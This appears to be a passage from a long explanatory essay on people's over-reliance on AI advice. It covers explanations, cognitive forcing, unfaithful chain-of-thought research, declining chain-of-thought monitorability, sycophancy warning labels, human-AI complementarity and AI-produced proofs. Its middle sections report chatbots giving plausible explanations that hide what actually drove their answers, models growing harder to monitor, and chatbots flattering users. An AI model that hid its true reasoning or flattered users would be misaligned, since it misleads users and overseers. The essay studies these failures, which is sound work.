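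But the researchers assigned only the explanations at random, and the rest of the model rests on correlations between people's questionnaire answers and their behaviour. Somebody who had just followed the AI's advice on several cars might call it competent and responsible to justify that choice. The direct correlation between getting an explanation and giving up right answers was 0.105, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 200 people. So the experiment shows how explanations might have opposing effects, but not that these explanations did harm overall.

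These explanations were also not the kind that Fok and Weld would expect to help, because people can't work out what a car is worth just from knowing that its mileage lowered the estimate.

### Making people think first

Designers can also keep the explanation as it is and make it harder for people to accept an answer without thinking. They can ask people to answer before seeing the AI's advice, or make them wait for it. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which predates modern chatbots, found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance significantly more than showing people explanations did.

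On the cost-benefit account, a drawn route makes the AI's answer easier to check, while a forced wait makes it slower to accept. The wait should therefore help most when people could catch the mistake if they tried, and less when the evidence is ambiguous, since looking at an ambiguous mole for thirty seconds doesn't make it clearer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues note that cognitive forcing also made people reject more of the AI's right answers. If an AI is right 80% of the time, its right answers outnumber its wrong ones by four to one. On yes-or-no questions, a measure that makes people reject an extra 20% of the wrong answers and an extra 5% of the right ones therefore leaves their scores unchanged. The measure may still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is the more dangerous mistake, as it would be for an officer deciding whether to trust a face match.

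People tended to perform best with the designs they trusted and liked least, so a company that chose a design by asking customers which they preferred would probably choose badly. The designs mainly helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy mental effort. People who prefer to avoid mental effort gained less, though they might need the help more.

In many experiments on AI advice, participants answer alone before they see the advice, which is a form of cognitive forcing. Most chatbot users see the AI's answer first, so these experiments may underestimate how much people over-rely on AI in everyday use.

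Fok and Weld describe a more radical proposal, "evaluative" AI, which presents the case for and against each option without recommending one. The garage's program would list what points to the alternator and what points to the battery, and the driver or the mechanic would have to choose. People would then have no recommendation to accept without thinking, and they would see the case for each answer instead of an explanation that supports only one.

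Fok and Weld make a similar point with a maze that has three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. Drawing a route to one exit doesn't show that the other two are farther away. They predict that the explanation would help only if it showed the shortest route to each exit, but they did not test this.

Evidence for and against a diagnosis will help a mechanic who knows what dim headlights mean more than a driver who doesn't. If the program weighs the evidence much better than its user, hiding its conclusion also withholds its most useful output. Fok and Weld warn that methods that make people think harder take time and effort and can leave them less satisfied.

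Cohen and colleagues considered the opposite approach for their visual puzzles, which was to take some decisions away from the person. If the AI's answer had counted whenever it gave one option a much higher probability than the next, and the student's answer had counted otherwise, accuracy would have been 69.5%. It was 60.5% when the students saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The researchers calculated this afterwards from the same students' answers, so a new experiment might show a smaller gain. The approach would also fail with a model that is confident when it is wrong, as ChatGPT-5 often was on the LSAT questions.

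### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act contains versions of both remedies. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose job candidates, require developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They also require human oversight by people who are able to stay aware of automation bias. These duties do not apply yet.

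The experiments give qualified support to the first duty. Interpreting an output is useful if it lets users check whether the output is right. A list of the features that influenced a car's price makes the output easier to interpret, but Matschak and colleagues' participants still couldn't verify the price. The researchers warn that laws requiring more explainability may not be enough if the explanations also increase over-reliance. A regulator could ask developers to show that users reject more wrong outputs with the explanation than without it, which would be harder than providing a heat map.

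Some older evidence supports the duty about automation bias. In Skitka's flight simulator, students who had heard about the bias followed fewer wrong instructions than other students, but missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce. Warning staff about automation bias might therefore prevent some wrongful rejections of candidates the system marks down, but it may not help staff notice problems the system doesn't flag.

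## What chatbots say about their own reasoning and ability

Most people who use a chatbot get no training in automation bias, and nobody else explains its answers to them. The chatbot supplies the answer, the reasons for it and the tone people use to judge how sure to be. If it describes its reasoning or ability misleadingly, they have little else to help them judge the answer.

### A convincing reason that isn't the real one

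An explanation can be plausible without accurately describing what produced the output, as Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave chatbots multiple-choice questions, such as whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence about sport, and told them to reason step by step before answering.

The prompt began with some solved examples. When their right answers were a mixture of (A) and (B), the model wrote that Rooney plays football, that players do shoot from outside the 18-yard box, and that the sentence is therefore plausible, which is correct. The researchers then reordered the options in the examples so that every right answer was (A). In the Rooney question, (A) stood for "implausible", and the model now chose it. Its explanation was that "eighteen" probably refers to a yard line in American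 football or golf, with no mention that all the examples had the answer (A).

A reader can see what is wrong with this explanation without looking inside the model. Only the order of the options in the examples had changed, so the order must have caused the new answer, and a faithful explanation would have mentioned it. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

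Those models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, are very old now. Newer "reasoning models" write out long working before they answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave two of them a similar test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and measured how often the model mentioned the hint when it had switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%.

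The user can supply the hint too. Suppose the doctor tells a chatbot that she thinks a mole is harmless and asks for its opinion. If she is right 70% of the time, the chatbot is right 80% of the time, and they judge independently, agreement between them should again mean a 90% chance of being right. But suppose that half the time the chatbot adopts her answer and writes a medical-sounding reason for it. Out of 100 moles, it echoes her on 50, and she is right on 35 of those. On the other 50, they agree on 31 and are both right on 28. In total, they agree on 81 moles and are right on 63 of them, or 78%.

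The doctor thinks she has a second opinion that makes her 90% sure, but the chatbot gave that answer because she had suggested it. A faithful rationale would have included this, and she would have known to ignore the answer.

### Reasoning that a model never writes down

There used to be a practical reason to expect a model's reasoning text to be at least partly faithful. A model that couldn't solve a long problem in one go had to write down intermediate steps, as most people do for long division, so the text had to contain some of the actual computation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that asking a model to think out loud puts more of the relevant computation into words. It adds that when an ordinary chatbot does this on request, the text is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else it writes.

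Reasoning text can still be informative even when it is incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) explains that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. But OpenAI also worried that this advantage might not last.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, gives figures for one of them. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take the student about six minutes.

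OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that models can do more without written reasoning when their initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects further evidence for the link with prediction and asks all the leading companies to publish their figures. Developers want better prediction for its own sake, so models' reasoning may become harder to follow without anyone intending it.

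Wang and colleagues also studied how well models can control the content of their reasoning text. Later stages of training, in which a model learns from rewards or from text that other models wrote, can increase this control. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out content when explicitly told to, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

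Neither ability proves that a particular piece of reasoning is unfaithful, and OpenAI calls both imperfect proxies. Someone who can multiply 12 by 15 in her head may still work it out honestly on paper. But there are now fewer problems for which a reader can argue that the model needed the steps on the page. In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

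Most of this research is about whether developers and automated monitors can catch a model misbehaving. Ordinary users see less of the model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI companies make available, found in May 2026 that OpenAI gave its customers summaries of its models' reasoning, not the full text. Some Anthropic models left the reasoning out unless a customer changed the setting. A user who sees only a summary can't check it against the reasoning, which itself may not accurately reflect the computation behind the answer.

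### What people make of reasoning text

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how reasoning text affects people who can't easily check an answer. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and showed each person eight difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1 had answered half of the problems wrongly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

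The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, R1's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, and arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Said it helped them see how the AI got its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | not asked |
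| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw none, and almost the same number of wrong ones. These figures don't support their conclusion that reasoning text makes people accept answers whether or not they are right. The results for the one-sided argument fit that conclusion better, since people accepted more right and wrong answers, but acceptance of wrong answers rose by only about four points.

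Each percentage in the two middle columns comes from roughly 100 judgements, so chance could easily produce a gap of ten points. Hearing both sides reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by about seven points, so its apparent advantage is only suggestive. The effect of the full reasoning on right answers is still fairly believable.

The last column shows how well people thought each text showed the way the AI had reached its answer. They gave the lowest ratings to R1's actual reasoning and the highest to a one-sided argument that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote after R1 had already answered.

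In the user studies in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people found R1's unedited reasoning the least interpretable of four kinds of text and the most mentally demanding. Palod and colleagues found that people accepted the answer 87% of the time when they called the reasoning helpful, but only 36% of the time when they called it unhelpful. This is the reverse of what we would expect if, as step 3 of the claim holds, people took their own confusion as a sign of superior intelligence. Most of the answers whose reasoning seemed unhelpful were wrong, so their distrust was usually justified. However, people rated the reasoning after judging the answer, and some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

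### How sure a chatbot sounds

A chatbot's tone can mislead people even if they ignore its reasons. When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, which researchers can read but users normally can't. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with how likely 301 participants thought each answer was to be right. The participants saw only the model's answer and explanation. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o mini, all far less capable than those of 2026.

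One of their measures is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect judge would score 100%, and somebody guessing would score 50%.

| Model and questions | Using the model's probabilities | Using people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 78% | 59% |

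The models' own confidence scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones moderately well, but most of that information never reached the reader. On the multiple-choice questions, people also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the models write explanations of different lengths that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People took these phrases roughly as intended. They also became more confident as the text got longer, from a bare statement of about nine words to a short explanation (typically 24 to 34 words) to a long one (typically 64 to 115, depending on the model). But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations (54% on the same measure) than with the bare statements (57%).

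Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the phrases matched the models' probabilities, so that people read "I am not sure" only when the model's probability was low. To do this, they kept only the existing ratings where phrase and probability happened to match. In those ratings, people's confidence better tracked whether the answers were correct for all three models.

Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions still didn't improve. People accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they replaced it, their answer was right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. The models were right on about half of the questions overall, so people had some idea of which answers were weak, but their replacements were no better.

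A chatbot's "I'm not sure" works like the check that flagged some of the doctor's moles. Overruling the hedged answers again helps her only if the chatbot hedges on wrong answers more than about 1.7 times as often as on right ones. If the chatbot's accuracy improves from 80% to 95%, the required ratio rises to about 8, because most of the answers it hedges on may well be right. An admission of doubt is most useful to someone who can look up the answer. If the doctor does so with this more accurate chatbot and gets 95% of the hedged answers right, the required ratio falls to 1, so hedging helps as long as it is even slightly more common on wrong answers.

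The wording may matter as well. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions, with or without answers from an imaginary AI search engine. When the engine's answers contained first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people were less confident in it, agreed with it less and answered more accurately. They seem to have been more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that first-person doubt works better, because the difference between the two wordings could be due to chance.

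### What developers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should admit uncertainty or ignorance when relevant, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Its reasoning text should reflect the true reasoning behind its answer. Claude should also protect people's ability to think for themselves, but it is acceptable for people to rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson.

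OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks a confident right answer as the best outcome, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one. It also tells models not to flatter users and, since October 2025, not to encourage emotional reliance or isolation from other people.

Ranking answers from best to worst doesn't settle how often a model should hedge. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 10 points, a hedged right answer 8, a hedged wrong answer −3 and a confident wrong answer −10. If the chance of being right is *p*, hedging scores higher on average when 8*p* − 3(1 − *p*) is greater than 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or when *p* is below about 78%. For a question about drug doses, a confident wrong answer might be worth −50 instead, and the model should then hedge whenever *p* is below about 96%. Both policies are consistent with the same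 ranking, but they would feel very different to use.

These documents set out aims that a model may not meet. It would be unfair to judge the models that Turpin and Steyvers tested by these aims, because those models are older. GPT-6 Astra is a fairer test, at least for readable reasoning, and OpenAI's own measurements showed that readability had worsened.

Commercial pressure may also work against modesty. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which users tended to prefer a sycophantic AI, one that flatters and agrees with them, over one that pushes back. It also cites a study in *Nature* which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A company that wants an honest chatbot could still end up with a less honest one by giving customers what they rate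 highly.

### A warning above the chat

Legislators are considering labels to warn people that chatbots may flatter them, especially to protect minors. Ibrahim and colleagues tested three such labels on 2,610 people. Each person described a real conflict with someone in their life to a chatbot and received eight replies. The chatbot was a 2024 version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable and justified.

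Some people saw no label, while others saw a banner above the chat throughout. The basic version said only that the chatbot was an AI and not a human. A second version warned that "it may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a third added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The basic label had no detectable effect on anything. The table shows what the other two did, in standard deviations, compared with no label.

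| Measure | Flattery label | Flattery label with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The results in the first four rows are statistically significant, and those in the last two are not. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change what people think of a flattering chatbot without reducing its influence on them.

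The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because all the effects are small. A person who saw the longest label would trust the chatbot's performance less than a person who saw none about 53% of the time, and the figure is the same for feeling less sure of being in the right. The researchers had decided in advance that effects below 0.15 were too small to matter, and several of the changes in opinion also fall below that threshold. The researchers can't rule out that the longest label had a meaningful effect on how right people felt, since the plausible range extends to a reduction of 0.20. The result for repairing the relationship is firmer, because the same label is unlikely to have helped by more than 0.09.

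Everyone in the experiment talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much influence the chatbot had, and so how much a label could have removed. Earlier studies found that flattering chatbots make people less willing to reconcile than more balanced ones do. It is also impossible to know which participants were in the wrong. Some may have behaved reasonably, and a label that made them doubt it would not have helped them.

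Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the labels addressed people's considered opinion of the chatbot, but the chatbot influenced people by making them feel understood, and no label changed that feeling. They cite older research in which flattery affected people who could see that it was insincere. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters its users but assume that they are immune.

*PaperTrail* (2026), a small study, found a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. Its 26 participants used an interface that traced the claims in a chatbot's answers about research back to evidence. They trusted the chatbot 0.44 standard deviations less than they did with an ordinary interface, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly. Several had little time to edit its answers, so some may have acted like the insurance clerk who clicks "accept" despite knowing the software is unreliable.

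Many chatbots carry a line warning that they can make mistakes. The label experiment used different wording, and it tested advice about a quarrel rather than answers that a user can look up, so its results apply to such warnings only indirectly. But a permanent warning appears over right and wrong answers alike. Users might respond by trusting every answer a little less, which would make them reject more of the right ones too, or by ignoring the warning. A note such as "I'm not sure about the dose" beside one figure gives users something specific to look up, provided that the chatbot tends to write it when the dose is wrong.

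## When the system really is more capable than its user

In many tasks, people are no longer mistaken to think that a machine is smarter than they are, although the popular claim treats this as a mistake. In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system for rare diseases in a study with 1,287 cases and 23 physicians. The system alone did better than the physicians did without it. A physician who thought the system was better than she was at such cases would probably have been right.

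A user can over-trust a system even when she is right that it is more capable than she is. Suppose a doctor who judges 70% of moles correctly uses a program that judges 97% correctly. If she believes it is right 99.9% of the time, she over-trusts it. She expects one mistake in 1,000 moles, but the program will make about 30. Knowing the true figure might not change which answers she accepts, but it would give her more reason to ask patients with a "benign" mole to come back if it changes.

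She can also be wrong about which moles the program is good at. It might do very well overall but badly on moles under a fingernail, where she would do better to trust herself.

### When a useful check does harm

With the 80% program, the doctor gained from a check that flagged half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. She accepted the unflagged answers and judged the flagged moles herself. The table shows what happens if she uses the same check on the 97% program.

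| Out of 1,000 answers | Program right 80% of the time | Program right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 720 | 873 |
| Right answers flagged | 80 | 97 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 100 | 15 |
| Chance that a flagged answer is right | 44% | 87% |
| Flagged moles she gets right herself | 126 | 78 |
| Total right | 846 (84.6%) | 951 (95.1%) |

She would have scored 97% by accepting every answer, so using the check now lowers her score by almost two points. The check still tells right answers from wrong ones as well as it did before, but the better program makes so few mistakes that most flagged answers are right. Setting a flagged answer aside helps only if the program's chance of being right about that mole is below her own 70%. With this check, flagged answers no longer meet that condition once the program is right more than about 92% of the time overall.

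The flags are still informative. If she sends the flagged moles for biopsy, and biopsies are always right, her accuracy rises to 98.5%, but this requires 112 biopsies.

### People who work with a better system

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, when most of the AI was much simpler than it is now. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and people with AI. On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone. The shortfall grew to 0.54 where the AI was stronger than people, but the combination beat both by 0.46 where people were stronger.

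One set of experiments used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was equally accurate on these two:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. The checking model may provide another reason. Someone who is right 55% of the time gains by replacing one of the system's answers only if it has less than a 55% chance of being right, while someone who is right 81% of the time gains by replacing any answer with less than an 81% chance.

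The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person alone and the AI alone. AI agents did nearly all the work, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. They call this a sanity check and say that larger independent audits are needed.

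Outperforming whichever of the two is better alone is a hard standard for a person working with an AI, and a hospital may not know in advance which one that is. But trials with doctors point the same way. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials, the latest from 2026, and doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in any of them.

People do worse than a stronger AI partly because they reject its right answers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. People also fail to correct many of the AI's wrong answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's top two answers to questions on which it had low confidence. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 points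 when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, when it was wrong.

Seeing an AI's answers may itself make people worse at catching its mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that people with AI help made errors more like the model's own. That undermines the usual argument for keeping a person involved. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that in medicine, a second reader adds safety only if they don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons as the first.

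Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven clinical case studies and found what they call a "dominance trap". When the AI is much stronger, people correct it less, which can stop the pair from outperforming the AI alone. But correcting it less is a loss only if people could have told which answers to correct. With the check in the table, the doctor would change about 40 of the 97% program's answers, and only about a quarter of those changes would be right, so she would do better by correcting it less.

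*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models the problem mathematically and finds that a person with AI help can outperform either one alone only while the AI's ability is below a certain level. Above that level, the AI does better without the person. The range in which the person helps narrows as the overlap between person and AI grows.

Pooling several opinions avoids some of these problems, because nobody has to know when to overrule the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI models, because people and AI made different mistakes. The number of people needed to outweigh an AI depends on how accurate it is. If all mistakes are unrelated, two doctors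 who each judge 70% of moles correctly should prevail when they both disagree with the 80% program, but it would take five such doctors to outweigh the 97% program.

### What explanations can still do

In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference to how well people performed with AI. In the 2026 analysis, AI improved people's performance over working alone by a larger margin when it came with explanations. Persuasion alone could again account for that gain, since people score higher when they agree more often with a system that is better than they are.

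*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured this kind of persuasion in 46 physicians, who were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% with a language model. When the physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched 77% of the time if a citation supported the advice and 34% of the time if not. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept their answer 35% of the time with a supporting citation and 92% without one. The physicians judged which citations were supportive, so other differences between the model's answers may explain part of these gaps.

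If the citations did cause the change, they help on average when the model alone is right more than about 1.3 times as often as the physician alone. For the doctor and the 97% program, the ratio is about 14, assuming their mistakes are unrelated. So she would benefit on average from citations even if they made her much worse at resisting the program's errors.

Explanations can also be useful without the user second-guessing each answer. Suppose the program has learned to call a mole dangerous whenever the photograph includes a ruler, because doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them. A doctor who sees one heat map that highlights the ruler may not suspect a problem, but an auditor who looks through 500 heat maps will notice the pattern, and the developer can then fix the fault for everybody. The auditor's time is also easier to justify than a minute of every doctor's time on every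 mole.

An explanation can also show users where the program is weak. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 moles are under fingernails, and the program classifies only 30 of those correctly, but 940 of the other 950. It still scores 97% overall. If the doctor follows a note to judge the fingernail moles herself, and gets her usual 70% of them right, the total rises to 97.5%. The note works where the check failed because it directs her to a group of cases on which the program is less accurate than she is.

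People affected by a decision have a different reason to want an explanation. It lets the litigant who has the receipt, for example, point out a fact that the court's AI missed. The system's 97% accuracy doesn't help her if it gets her case wrong. Psychologists call this a "broken leg" case, after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema when an observer knows he has just broken his leg.

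Finally, people can learn from explanations. If the doctor studied the program's reasons until she was right about 90% of moles, including the flagged ones, the check would be worth using again and would raise her accuracy to 97.4%. This works only if the reasons are true of moles, because a doctor who learned to look for rulers would get worse.

### Should an authority's judgement replace one's own?

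Philosophers call someone in a much better position to know about a subject an epistemic authority. In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, Linda Zagzebski argued for preemption, the view that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces the person's own reasons rather than simply adding to them. According to Baril's review of the book, Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so a mole program could presumably be one too.

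The main argument for preemption is about track records. Jäger (2022), in a survey also titled *Epistemic Authority*, traces it to Joseph Raz, who held that a person can match the authority's record only by letting its judgement replace hers altogether. The 97% program is an example, since the doctor loses accuracy when she mixes in her own opinion. But she beat the 80% program by overruling some of its answers. The argument therefore holds only if she can't tell when the authority is probably less reliable than she is.

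One objection is that authorities don't know everything. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and left without giving a reason. Bocheński obeyed. The instructor knew the route by heart, but he may not have considered Bocheński's reasons for choosing the higher altitude.

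Suppose an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible, and a layperson looks up on a clear evening and sees nothing. Constantin and Grundmann, who defend preemption, reply that she may trust her eyes, because the astronomer is no longer an authority on a question she can settle as well as he can. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then also lose his authority if she looked up and saw the comet, which is absurd.

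Even a doctor who accepts every answer a program gives can use her own reasons to judge how likely each answer is to be right. Suppose the program is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. It is then right 98.7% of the time when they agree and 93.3% when they disagree. If she replaced her reasons with the program's verdict, she would be 97% sure in both cases. She should follow the program either way, but a 7% risk of missing a cancer may justify a biopsy when a 1% risk doesn't. Preemptionists worry about counting the same evidence twice, and they have a point if the program has already taken account of everything she noticed. Its mistakes and hers would then tend to coincide, and her agreement would add less.

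Jennifer Lackey, who rejects preemption as a general policy in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), has also argued that it traps people who grew up in irrational communities. They choose bad authorities by the standards those authorities taught them, and preemption then leaves them with no reasons of their own to object. Jäger answers that a real authority must actually be better informed, but admits that this doesn't help people who pick the wrong one. Someone who judges a flattering chatbot reliable because it agrees with him has much the same problem.

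Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks that some AI systems could be authorities but that the objections to preemption are stronger for them. A human expert may hesitate or contradict herself, which warns others to be careful, while an opaque system may give no such sign. Lange proposes that people should defer to a proven system by default, but hold back in any of these situations:

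- The question is outside the field in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

These conditions fit the fingernail moles, the rulers and the litigant's receipt. They are harder to apply to a system that doesn't show which facts it used, so a list of those facts could help even if nobody can follow how the system reached its answer from them. The conditions also leave open how strong a reason has to be. A doctor with a vague feeling about a mole has a reason of her own, but following such feelings could lower her accuracy by more than two points.

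Other philosophers deny that accuracy is enough to make something an authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems can't have genuine expertise, however well they predict, and rejects the idea that people are obliged to rely on them. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes a widely held view that scientists need to trust one another and can trust only those who are accountable for what they do. Trust in this sense is more than expecting good outputs. A scientist can hold a careless colleague responsible for a false result, but not a program. This is a good reason to make some person answerable for a program's results, but it doesn't show that the doctor would do better to ignore the 97% program.

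### Proofs that nobody has to understand

In mathematics, people can sometimes be sure of an answer without understanding it or trusting whoever produced it. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced an AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The company's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) says that the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and that Lean, a program that checks proofs, accepted it.

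Scott Aaronson, who co-posed the conjecture, believed the proof before he understood it. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) gives two reasons, that Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had gone through it and understood it. He had seen an earlier proof turn out to be wrong. Two mathematicians published that 19-page proof in 2019, and it looked "very approachable and clear", according to Aaronson's *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*.

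Lean requires every step of a proof to be written in a formal language, and checks that each one follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. The check is just as reliable if the proof came from a random number generator. People still have to make sure that the statement Lean checked is the one they meant, because a wrong definition would give them a valid proof of some other theorem, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the AI proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code, which would take about 200 days to read at a line a second without sleeping.

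A proof can also be certified long before anyone understands it. When OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October 2026, some came with Lean certificates, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human.

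Understanding is still useful for working out what a theorem means. After the announcement about the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a computer scientist told his 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Lean had certified the theorem but not any summary of it. The theorem rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which Aaronson and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist.

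Most questions people ask a chatbot can't have a certificate of this kind. No set of axioms implies that a particular mole is harmless. Lean could confirm that a dose follows from a patient's weight, but not that the nurse typed the weight correctly or that the patient needs the drug. Whether a tenant has to pay for a broken boiler depends on what happened to the boiler, the terms of the lease and how a court would interpret a word like "reasonable".

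The lack of a certificate also makes an AI's success in mathematics weak evidence of how well it performs in other fields. Suppose an AI finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 50. Lean rejects the other 49, and the public sees only the one that works. If the same AI gave correct legal advice one time in 50, it would be useless, because nothing would filter out the bad advice before it reached the tenant. A list of published proofs therefore doesn't show how often the AI is wrong when nobody checks.

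The tenant is probably not using the same AI either. PSI used an Anthropic model that is not available to the public. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes how GPT-5.5 made little progress when he set it to work on a problem he had long hoped to solve himself. About a month later he received a write-up of an AI proof, which he presumed was correct.

An AI that can settle a famous conjecture is probably better at reading a lease than one that can't do algebra. But the tenant would learn more from seeing how his own chatbot did on 50 lease questions that a lawyer had already answered than from the proofs. Even if it got all 50 right, it could still get as many as 6% of such questions wrong.
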